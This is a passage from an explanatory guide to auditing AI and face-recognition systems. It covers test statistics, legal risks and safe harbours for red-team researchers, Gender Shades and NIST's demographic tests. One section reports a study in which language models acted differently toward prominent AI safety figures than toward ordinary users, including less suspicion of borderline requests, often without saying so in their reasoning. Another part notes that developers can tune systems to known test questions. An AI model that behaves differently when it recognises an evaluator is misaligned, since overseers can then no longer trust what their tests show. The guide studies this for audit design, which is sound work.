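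Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents achieves no more than an auditor with none. He said auditors primarily need access to people. An engineer can explain in minutes which of two conflicting test reports describes the released model, while an outsider might search the files for weeks. Chiodo overstates this, since researchers have found hateful and child-abuse material in widely used training datasets by examining the data. But he is right that disclosure alone can leave an auditor stuck, and Casper and colleagues also count technical help from developers as a form of outside-the-box access.

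However, Chiodo warns that auditors who work alongside employees and drink with them on Fridays will find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An auditor can reduce the risk by interviewing staff for a fixed period and writing the report elsewhere.

### How many tests are enough

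Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 300 questions about self-harm and gets 300 safe answers. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If that rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If 300 tests produce no unsafe answers, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe answers is about 1%. That result is compatible with as many as 10,000 unsafe answers if users ask a million similar questions. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

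The formula holds only if the test questions resemble the ones users ask and each test adds new information. Thirty rewordings of one question do not count as thirty independent tests. The bound does not apply to someone who deliberately searches for a weakness. Casper and colleagues observe that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions, which is the statistical part of the argument for white-box access.

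Comparing two groups takes more cases than many people expect. Suppose a system makes errors for 5% of one group and 10% of another. The usual convention is to accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist, and to want an 80% chance, called 80% power, of detecting one that does. The approximate number of cases needed in each group is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

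Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. With error rates of 0.05 and 0.10, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 cases per group.

| True error rates in the two groups | Approximate cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 70 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 5% and 7.5% | 1,470 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,320 |

With only 100 cases per group, an audit would miss a difference between rates of 5% and 10% almost three times in four. A finding of "no significant difference" may therefore mean only that the auditors tested too few people. Readers can check this if the report gives the size of each group and the range of differences consistent with the data.

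### Systems that change or recognise the test

These calculations also assume that the system stays the same throughout the audit. An auditor who tests women's faces in March and men's in June may be comparing two versions of the software. It is safer to alternate between the groups, record the date and version of every test, and repeat a fixed set of inputs at intervals. If the answers to the fixed set shift by more than their usual variation, the system has probably changed.

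Casper and colleagues warn that a company that knows the test questions can also correct its system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors can guard against this by keeping some questions secret and using them only once.

Language models create a further problem, because they can respond to signs of who is using them. Zhong and colleagues tested this in a large paired experiment with 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the American public. For each identity, Claude did the same four tasks, with about 100 items in each: predicting its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimating its chance of solving hard problems, grading answers, and responding to requests that might be harmful. Because every identity got the same items, differences in difficulty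 could not explain the results.

On average, Claude responded only slightly differently to well-known AI figures than to the general public. With the well-known figures, it was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the problems. It also gave them grades 0.11 points lower out of 10. It did not refuse them less often.

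Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence in its predictions fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the result for ordinary users. The model was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. This second result is less certain because it varied with the email address used. Her published address reduced suspicion by 11 points, but an invented work address reduced it by only 3.3, little more than the 2.8-point standard deviation expected from chance in an average of 100 items.

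The researchers then repeated two of the tasks on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower in 22 of the models when the user was identified as Askell than with an ordinary user, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Reading the models' written reasoning would often not have revealed this effect. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning traces, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in fewer than 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

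The study mostly measured what models reported about themselves, not how well they performed important tasks, and it does not show that models deceive auditors. The researchers had also used a pilot to choose tasks on which identity seemed to matter. They found no effect on some more objective tasks, such as judging whether transcripts showed another model cheating. Still, a prominent safety researcher who tests a model under their own name may see more cautious behaviour than other users do. Testing only under invented names would miss special treatment of real people. Auditors cannot rely on a fixed list of names either, since Askell ranked first for Claude but 45th for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. It is better to run the same test under several identities, including ordinary ones.

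Chiodo would go further and sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real interactions does not help auditors anticipate problems. Sampling could still show whether a model behaves the same way in ordinary use as it did in the test, but the company holds most of its users' conversations, and users have good reasons not to want strangers reading them.

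## Legal risks for outside auditors and how they are reduced

Many audit methods that don't require a company's cooperation break its rules. Test accounts usually need invented identities, which many sites forbid, and scraping often breaches a site's terms. Testing whether a chatbot will write hate speech requires asking it to do so, which can also break the rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading AI companies' terms prohibited independent tests for most sensitive flaws. Breaking such terms is rarely a crime, but it gives the company grounds to close an account or sue.

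| Risk | What can trigger it | Who can act | Can the company remove the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Fake accounts, scraping or prompts that the terms forbid | The company | Yes, by waiving those terms for research |
| Computer-misuse law | Getting past a password or similar barrier without permission | The company and prosecutors | Largely, by authorising the access |
| Copyright and anti-circumvention law | Copying protected work, or bypassing a technical lock on it | Copyright owners, and prosecutors in some cases | Only for material it owns |
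| Privacy law | Collecting data about people who have not agreed | Regulators and the people concerned | No |
| Account suspension | Activity that looks like misuse | The company | Yes, by exempting researchers or reinstating them on appeal |

### What US courts have decided

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. It also lets companies sue. If breaking a website's terms made access unauthorised, an academic could be prosecuted for creating a fake job applicant to audit a site that bans false profiles.

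Two computer scientists at Northeastern University, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, went to court over the risk of being prosecuted for their research. They wanted to test whether hiring sites such as LinkedIn and Monster ranked candidates differently by race or gender. They planned to create fictitious job seekers and vacancies, label them as fictitious so that real users would not be misled, and compare the rankings. A senior Justice Department official testified that he did not expect a prosecution over such research, but would not rule one out.

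In March 2020 the US District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that violating a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the CFAA. Judge John Bates reasoned that these terms are long, changeable and seldom read, so they give users poor notice of what is criminal, and that enforcing them criminally would let every site owner define crimes. On his reading, people access a computer without authorisation only if they bypass an "authentication gate", such as a password check. Researchers who log in to accounts they created themselves do not bypass such a gate.

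Bates did not decide whether the First Amendment protects such research, whether a cease-and-desist letter (a formal demand to stop) makes later visits unauthorised, or whether researchers may give false or borrowed business details to pass a check. Companies can still sue for breach of contract. The law firm ZwillGen (2020) notes that the decision does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia.

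The Supreme Court considered the same law in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had searched a police database for personal gain, and an appeals court had upheld his conviction for exceeding authorised access (National Law Review, 2020). In June 2021 the Court reversed that decision by six votes to three, because the officer was allowed to use the database and his improper motive did not turn the search into hacking. The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but a footnote left undecided whether only technical barriers can close it or whether contracts and policies can too. A company can therefore still argue that its terms shut an auditor out.

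Techdirt's *Appeals Court Says That Scraping Public Data Off A Website* (2022) covers a preliminary ruling in April 2022 in favour of hiQ, a data analytics firm, in its dispute with LinkedIn over scraping. But in November the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment. Someone who scrapes public pages can therefore have a good defence under hacking law and still be liable for breach of contract.

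None of these cases concerned prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Longpre and colleagues note that when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking ChatGPT to gather evidence. They also identify a risk under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Researchers petitioned for an exemption to investigate bias in generative AI. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, largely because it thought the obstacles to this research came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from section 1201.

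### Four disputes

Companies can obstruct an audit without winning a lawsuit. Researchers at New York University ran the Ad Observatory, which used a browser extension to collect the political adverts that volunteers saw on Facebook. Facebook told them to stop in October 2020 and disabled their accounts in August 2021. It said the extension gathered data about people who had not consented, and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An FTC official replied publicly that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. By then, the researchers had also lost access to Facebook's advert archive and to CrowdTangle, which their other work relied on.

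AlgorithmWatch had a similar experience with Instagram, which Facebook owned. In 2020 it recruited volunteers whose browsers recorded what appeared in their feeds, and it reported that Instagram seemed to favour pictures of people showing more skin. Facebook told the group in May 2021 that the project broke Instagram's terms and European data protection law, since a feed contains other people's posts. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue, ended the project in July and deleted the data. Facebook denied threatening it. No court considered whether the project was lawful, because AlgorithmWatch did not think it could afford a court case.

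Clearview AI, which built its face recognition database by scraping photographs from the web, subpoenaed civil society researchers in 2021 while defending privacy lawsuits in Illinois. The researchers, including the group Open The Government, had investigated the company but were not parties to the lawsuits. Clearview demanded records that included their communications with journalists, then withdrew the subpoenas after the demands became public. Such a subpoena can endanger confidential sources and use up a small group's legal budget.

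The fourth dispute did reach a judgment, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* (2024). The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, had published reports on hate speech and misinformation on Twitter, now X. According to the judgment, X sued in July 2023 and alleged that CCDH had scraped tweets from ten reinstated accounts, although X's terms prohibited scraping. X also alleged that CCDH had used another organisation's login to Brandwatch, a service that analyses social media posts under licence from X. X claimed to have lost at least tens of millions of dollars, mostly because advertisers left after the reports appeared.

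Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's suit against CCDH on 25 March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He relied partly on California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets courts quickly dismiss claims that target speech on public issues. Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic (2024), which filed a brief supporting CCDH, explains that he treated the group's newsgathering and writing as protected activity. X's lawyer had argued that the case was about users' privacy. Courthouse News' *Judge dumps X data scraping suit against hate speech monitor* reports that Breyer found this hard to reconcile with the complaint's focus on the content of CCDH's reports, and that he refused to let X file an amended complaint.

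The hacking claim failed on a narrower ground. Breyer held that the cost of X's internal investigation was not the kind of technological harm the CFAA covers. X had counted that cost toward the loss of at least $5,000 that a company suing under the law usually has to show. A company that could show damage to its servers might have a stronger claim, so the ruling gives auditors no general right to scrape or to borrow a login.

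X appealed, and the digital rights group EFF and three other organisations urged the appeals court not to let X use contract and hacking law to suppress criticism. They also argued that journalists and researchers depend heavily on scraping. The judges seemed sceptical of X's case at a hearing in autumn 2026, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the non-profits could be liable for publishing true information. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

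Defending a lawsuit can ruin an auditor financially, even when its defence is strong. Media Matters, another watchdog, said it had spent millions of dollars fighting X, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). In December 2025 an appeals court allowed X to continue suing Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore, because the group had waited too long to seek an order against those cases.

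### Legal and technical safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to make two such promises. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue, would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA and would waive any terms that prohibit it. Under the technical safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would reinstate any that it had wrongly suspended.

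The technical promise matters because a company can stop a test without going to court, by suspending the researcher's account. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's co-authors, while he was showing that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

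Fear of losing access also affects what people study. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues of an incentive to choose milder problems, and much of the work concentrated on OpenAI's popular models and on Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and test without an account. These were informal conversations with people who had gone ahead with safety research, so we can't tell from them how many others gave up.

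Companies have serious reasons for their restrictions. A tool that collects one volunteer's feed may also capture the posts of friends who never agreed, and someone seeking instructions for a weapon can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues respond by making protection depend on conduct. Researchers would have to:

- test only the systems that the policy covers;
- avoid disrupting services or harming users;
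- stop if they come across private data, report it and delete their copies;
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Anyone who broke these rules would lose the protection, and existing laws against misuse would still apply.

Protection that depends on a researcher's conduct works better against lawsuits than against account suspensions. A court can examine the conduct afterwards, but a company has to decide within minutes whether a stream of alarming prompts comes from a criminal. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for their use of the system. Companies could instead let researchers appeal a suspension, which is easier to set up but interrupts the research. Approval in advance is better for the most dangerous subjects, since a company can't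 take back an answer its system has already given.

In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide what counts as good faith, so a researcher could follow every rule and still lose protection. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbour is removing this discretion.

### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, although Longpre and colleagues found its scope ambiguous. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers, grant them limited exemptions from their terms and support them if a third party brings a claim.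 It covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so a bank's adoption would not protect someone testing its chatbot against a claim by the developer of the underlying model. HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement and did not mention protection against account suspension.

Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, found that leading developers kept tighter control of their own programmes. OpenAI selected and commissioned the members of its testing network. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic supported researchers' right to publish but asked them to coordinate the timing, and allowed only the actions "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. That condition suits security bugs, which one demonstration can prove, but not discrimination audits, because comparing error rates between two groups can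 take hundreds or thousands of tests.

Public authorities have done less to reduce these risks. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told Johnson that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". It also doesn't stop companies from suing. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre observe in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

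Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten state bills on frontier models, four of which had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills did not penalise researchers, but they also lacked a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses a frontier model. Disclose.io expects developers to refuse more security-related requests as they try to show that they are preventing cyberattacks. This would hinder auditors who use one model to help test another system.

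Developers that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet conditions much like those Longpre and colleagues proposed. But the code is voluntary and concerns the most capable models, so it doesn't protect someone auditing a hiring tool.

### Checks before an audit starts

An auditor should read the current terms, keep a dated copy and check that any safe harbour covers the kind of flaw being tested for. A policy limited to security will not protect an auditor who tests for racial bias. HackerOne advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct before they engage in it. This is sensible for a security test, but asking warns the company that an audit is coming, so an auditor who needs to see how the system normally behaves should ask a lawyer instead.

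Auditors face less legal risk if they use public pages or accounts they created themselves than if they borrow a login. X based one of its claims against CCDH on a borrowed login. Audit teams should agree in advance to pause and take legal advice if they receive a cease-and-desist letter, because *Sandvig* did not settle whether continuing after one counts as unauthorised access.

Both Facebook disputes involved data about people who had not volunteered. An auditor can reduce this problem by removing other people's names and posts before the data leaves a volunteer's device, and by setting a date for deleting the rest. University researchers will usually need approval from an ethics board, which Wilson had obtained. Auditors need legal advice before running tests that might generate illegal images. Longpre and colleagues warn that producing some material is a crime whatever the purpose, and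 a company's promise does not bind prosecutors.

Auditors should also know who will pay for a lawyer and get that commitment in writing from a university, newsroom or insurer. Running the tests from a separate account, where the terms allow one, is sensible because a suspension then does not halt other projects. Auditors should write emails and notes on the assumption that the company's lawyers may later read them, and keep the names of confidential sources elsewhere.

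## Building a test that shows whom a system fails: facial analysis

Joy Buolamwini began auditing face software because of an art installation she built as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. The installation used a commercial face-tracking program to let people control it by moving their heads. The system worked unreliably for darker-skinned users, so a lighter-skinned member of the team had to demonstrate it. According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, Buolamwini, who is Black, then submitted photographs of herself to several commercial programs. In several cases they found no face, and when they did find one, they consistently got her gender wrong.

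A few photographs of one person can't show whether a product fails a whole group, so Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) assembled a new set of test faces for *Gender Shades*. They ran three commercial gender classifiers on it, which label a photographed face female or male.

### Why existing benchmarks hid the problem

Developers measure face software against benchmarks, which are shared sets of test images. The standard benchmark for face recognition was Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers estimated to be 77.5% male and 83.5% white. One system scored 97.35% on it, with no breakdown by race or gender. A system that made no mistakes on white faces but got 16% of the others wrong would have scored about the same.

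People often used face-detection software to find pictures for benchmarks, which added to the problem because faces that the software missed never entered the test. The US government's IJB-A benchmark, released in 2015, avoided this and aimed for geographic diversity. But Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the skin type of its 500 subjects and found that 79.6% were lighter-skinned. In Adience, a benchmark for gender classification, the figure was 86.2%. Darker-skinned women made up 7.4% of Adience and 4.4% (22 people) of IJB-A. One caption in their paper gives the 4.4% figure for Adience, but the paper's tables show that it belongs to IJB-A.

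Earlier researchers had looked for ethnic differences in gender classification, but their tests could easily miss them. A 2015 study by NIST, the US standards institute, used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations were in Africa or the Caribbean. Another study sorted everyone into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian" and reported that ethnicity had no effect.

### Choosing and labelling 1,270 faces

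Buolamwini and Gebru needed a wide range of skin tones, similar numbers of women and men, and photographs they could legally reuse. National parliaments offered all of these, since governments post members' portraits online. The researchers chose countries from a world ranking of parliaments by share of women. Rwanda ranked first, and Senegal and South Africa were the next African countries on the list. Iceland, Finland and Sweden also ranked near the top and have mostly lighter-skinned populations.

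| Parliament | People | Women | Darker-skinned |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 437 | 41.4% | 79.2% |
| Senegal | 149 | 43.0% | 100% |
| Rwanda | 75 | 60.0% | 100% |
| Sweden | 349 | 46.7% | 4.9% |
| Finland | 197 | 42.6% | 1.0% |
| Iceland | 63 | 47.6% | 0% |
| All six | 1,270 | 44.6% | 46.4% |

They labelled skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries, and people within one category can look very different. Skin tone also affects photographs, since default camera settings suit lighter skin. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). Dermatologists developed it to assess how skin reacts to sun. Three annotators, including both authors, labelled every face, and a surgical dermatologist decided the final skin type.

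Types IV and V are hard to tell apart in a photograph, so the researchers merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker". People on the border between III and IV were still hard to classify, but the researchers kept their number small by choosing countries at opposite ends of the scale. They inferred gender from names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories because the products did. The companies did not say whether they meant gender identity or biological sex.

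The researchers included a Chinese product partly because earlier work had found that face recognition performs better on the population where its developers are based. But their test set included no Asian parliament, so they could not check whether the product did better on Asian faces.

### What the three products got wrong

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. None of the three had published its accuracy on an existing gender benchmark, and Face++'s terms disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Because the auditors had no company claims to check, they compared how well each product worked for different groups.

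| Group | Microsoft error | Face++ error | IBM error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
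| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

These error rates are the shares of each group that a product misclassified. The paper describes the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would normally mean the share of "female" answers that were wrong, but its figures are consistent only with the first definition.

Breaking the results down by gender and skin type together matters most for Face++. Nearly all its errors on darker-skinned people were on women, since it misclassified 16.5% of the group overall but only 0.7% of the men. For women with the darkest skin, type VI, MIT News reported error rates of 46.5% and 46.8% in two of the three products, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

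The overall error is the average of the error on each group, weighted by the group's share of the test set. This makes it possible to estimate how IBM's product would have scored on a benchmark with IJB-A's mix of people, if its error on each group had stayed the same.

| Group | IBM error | Share of the parliamentarians | Points added to overall error | Share of IJB-A | Points added to overall error |
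|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 34.7% | 21.3% | 7.4 | 4.4% | 1.5 |
| Darker-skinned men | 12.0% | 25.0% | 3.0 | 16.0% | 1.9 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 7.1% | 23.3% | 1.7 | 20.2% | 1.4 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.3% | 30.3% | 0.1 | 59.4% | 0.2 |
| Overall (before rounding) | | | 12.1 | | 5.1 |

The product's overall error would fall by more than half even though the product had not improved. Its failure on darker-skinned women would account for only 1.5 points, which a developer could easily attribute to a few difficult photographs.

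The differences are too large to be chance. The test included about 271 darker-skinned women, so IBM's 34.7% error rate represents about 94 mistakes. The data are consistent with a true rate between roughly 29% and 40%. Among about 385 lighter-skinned men, IBM's system made one mistake.

Photo quality is a more serious alternative explanation, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the official portraits were similar for both skin groups. The error rates for darker-skinned women there were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. No product's error rate exceeded 5.7% for any other group. South Africa had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the error rates for that group are imprecise, but photo quality can't account for most of the gap.

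The audit does not establish that skin colour itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that darker skin may go together with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data. IBM researchers later concluded that skin type alone had little effect on the classifier's decisions. An auditor can show whom a product fails without knowing why, but the company has to find the cause before it can fix the problem. The results also apply only to the products as they were in spring 2017, and a re-test in 2018 found them much improved.

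### From classifying faces to matching them

People often cited Gender Shades as evidence that face recognition was biased. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a NIST report, objected that the study had tested gender classifiers, not face recognition. A gender classifier assigns one face to one of two categories that its developers built in. Recognition software has no built-in categories of person. It converts each of two faces into a list of numbers, calculates how similar the lists are, and declares a match if the similarity score reaches a threshold.

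The objection is correct. People often misuse the results by treating a 34.7% error rate in labelling gender as the chance that police software will name the wrong person. But Grother and colleagues also called the work a cautionary tale, because it showed that a person's demographic group can greatly affect software that processes faces. A separate test was needed to find out whether the same was true of face matching.

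In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran a small test of Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service (Snow, 2018, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). The group loaded 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs into Rekognition and searched them for the faces of all current members of Congress, using Amazon's default settings. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members to people who had been arrested. The test cost $12.33.

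People of colour made up 20% of Congress but nearly 40% of the false matches, about eleven of the 28. Roughly one in ten members of colour was falsely matched, compared with one in 25 of the others. If race had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would have occurred less than 2% of the time.

Searching a large database makes the error rate per person much higher than the error rate per comparison. Rekognition compared 535 members of Congress with 25,000 photographs, making about 13.4 million comparisons, and wrongly matched only one pair in 480,000. But because each member was compared with all 25,000 photographs, 5% of the members were falsely matched.

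### The dispute over the threshold

The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises Amazon's reply. The company said the default threshold of 80% suited tasks such as finding celebrities on social media, and that its documentation recommended 99% for law enforcement. The ACLU answered that a product with such an inaccurate default and so little guidance was dangerous.

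A higher threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more true ones. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, warns that similarity scores are not probabilities, so an "80%" match may not have an 80% chance of being right.

The default was a reasonable setting to test, because a police department that doesn't read the documentation will use it. But the count of 28 doesn't show how many false matches there would be at 99%, or whether the racial difference would remain. The ACLU could have answered Amazon's objection in advance by running the test at both settings, presumably for about another $12.

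Amazon also said police should use the tool only to "narrow the field", according to MIT Technology Review's *Lawmakers will look more closely at facial-recognition software*. This suggests a different kind of search, in which the threshold may not matter. NIST explains that police systems have historically returned a fixed number of the most similar faces, however low their scores. If the person in the photograph isn't in the database, every face on the list is wrong, and only a human investigation can clear the people on it.

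Amazon's other objection concerned the arrest photographs. If people of colour were over-represented among them, members of Congress of colour would have had more chances of a false match. An example from NIST illustrates the effect. If *f* is the chance that two different people from the same group falsely match, and *n* is the number of people from that group in the database, then the share of searches that produce a false match is approximately

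*f* × *n*

Suppose a database contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and false matches occur only within each sex. If *f* is 1 in 100,000 for women and 1 in 10 million for men, about 20% of searches for women who aren't in the database will produce a false match, compared with 0.8% of searches for such men. Women get worse results, even though they make up only a fifth of the database, because the software is worse at telling them apart. If *f* were the same for both sexes, men would get worse results.

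Snow gives no racial breakdown of the arrest photographs, so the ACLU's result could reflect the software, the database or both. The cause matters for deciding whether Amazon should change its algorithm, but it matters less to someone police search for in a real database of arrest photographs, which may have the same racial imbalance.

### What NIST had measured, and what it added in 2019

NIST was already studying demographic differences before the ACLU's test. Besides its 2015 work on gender classification, it had published roughly monthly reports since 2017 on differences in one-to-one matching, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. But NIST had not reported such differences for one-to-many searches, the kind police run, in which software looks for one face in a large database.

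The 2019 study covered both tasks and used much larger collections of photographs. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four US government sources: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. The mugshots came with race labels. For the other images, the researchers used country of birth instead, choosing 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

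Many earlier academic studies held the false positive rate constant across groups and compared how often the software missed true matches, which hid differences in false positives. An operator normally sets one threshold for everyone, so Grother and colleagues instead used the same threshold for every group and measured both kinds of error.

The largest differences were in false positive rates, which often varied between groups by a factor of ten and sometimes by more than 100. In the application photographs, false positives were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among those born in Eastern Europe. Several algorithms developed in China did not have high rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters. In US mugshots, rates were highest for American Indians and also elevated for African Americans and Asians. Women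 had two to five times as many false positives as men in one-to-one matching, and rates were higher among children and older people.

False negatives, in which the software fails to recognise the same person in two photographs, usually varied between groups by a factor of less than three. In mugshots, Black people had the lowest rates. In border photographs, which were of poorer quality, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. Some systems were more likely to confuse Black people with someone else but no more likely to fail to recognise them. These errors have different consequences, so it is misleading to say simply that face recognition is "less accurate" for Black people.

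One-to-many searches often had the same problem. Price (2019) reports in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* that African American women had higher rates of false positives in searches of a database of 1.6 million mugshots. But some developers' search algorithms, including one from Idemia, showed no detectable differences. The fairest algorithms were also among the most accurate, so a buyer doesn't have to accept large demographic differences to get an accurate system.

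The security industry's trade association, SIA (2020), read the data more favourably, pointing out that only four of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had false match rates above 1% for any demographic group. This is a fair point, since one group's error rate can be many times another's while both are low. But 1% is a poor standard for software that searches a large database. In the ACLU's test, one error per 480,000 comparisons was enough to produce false matches for 5% of the people searched.

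### Current differences between groups

Face recognition has become much more accurate since then. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the miss rate in one of NIST's one-to-one tests fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025. The relative differences between groups have been more persistent. For example, if error rates fall from 2% to 1% for men and from 4% to 2% for women, the rate for women is still twice the rate for men.

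NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares pairs of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, using high-quality portraits. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that it falsely matches three pairs in 100,000 overall. From the March 2025 results, the Federation of American Scientists calculated that:

- the best-performing algorithm falsely matched West African women over 65 about 358 times as often as Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, or about one pair in 50 compared with one in 15,000;
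- among the top ten algorithms, the average false match rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans;
- the same ten had rates about 4.6 times as high for women as for men.

The first of these figures is the least reliable, because it compares the extremes of many small groups. Mislabelled photographs can also inflate such ratios, since two pictures of one person filed under different names will look like a false match. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation that the racial difference in practice was a factor of about 1.5. He has an interest in reporting a low figure, but he may also have seen more of the systems in use.

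NIST's latest one-to-many test, on a database of 349,746 people, also found very uneven results. One algorithm produced false matches for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women. The database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women, and adjusting for this reduces the ratio to about 60. For another algorithm, no group's false match rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. NIST advises operators to learn how their own algorithm behaves and to set the threshold for the group with the most false matches. Some companies have substantially reduced these differences over successive versions, but the Federation found others whose relative differences had stayed the same or grown.

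### Official portraits and street cameras

Neither Gender Shades nor NIST's 2019 study used images from street cameras. The parliamentarians in Gender Shades face the camera in good light, while a suspect on CCTV may be looking down, far away and partly hidden. Buolamwini and Gebru deliberately chose easier photographs and expected more errors on difficult ones.

The type of photograph can affect how often an algorithm misses a match. The Federation of American Scientists describes an algorithm that missed about one match in 500 when comparing mugshots, but about one in 30 when comparing a kiosk photograph with visa photographs. Poor lighting can also affect groups differently, because cameras may underexpose darker skin.

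False positives are harder to predict. NIST replies to critics of its images that the demographic differences appear even in good portraits, so bad photography can't be their only cause. Poor images may widen or narrow the differences, depending on the algorithm, and NIST has not yet fully measured this. Tests on portraits can therefore show that software distinguishes between people in some groups less well, but not how large the difference will be on a police department's own footage. To measure that, an auditor would need many street images of people whose identities are known, and the Federation notes that no large collection of this kind exists with demographic labels.

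### Wrongful arrests

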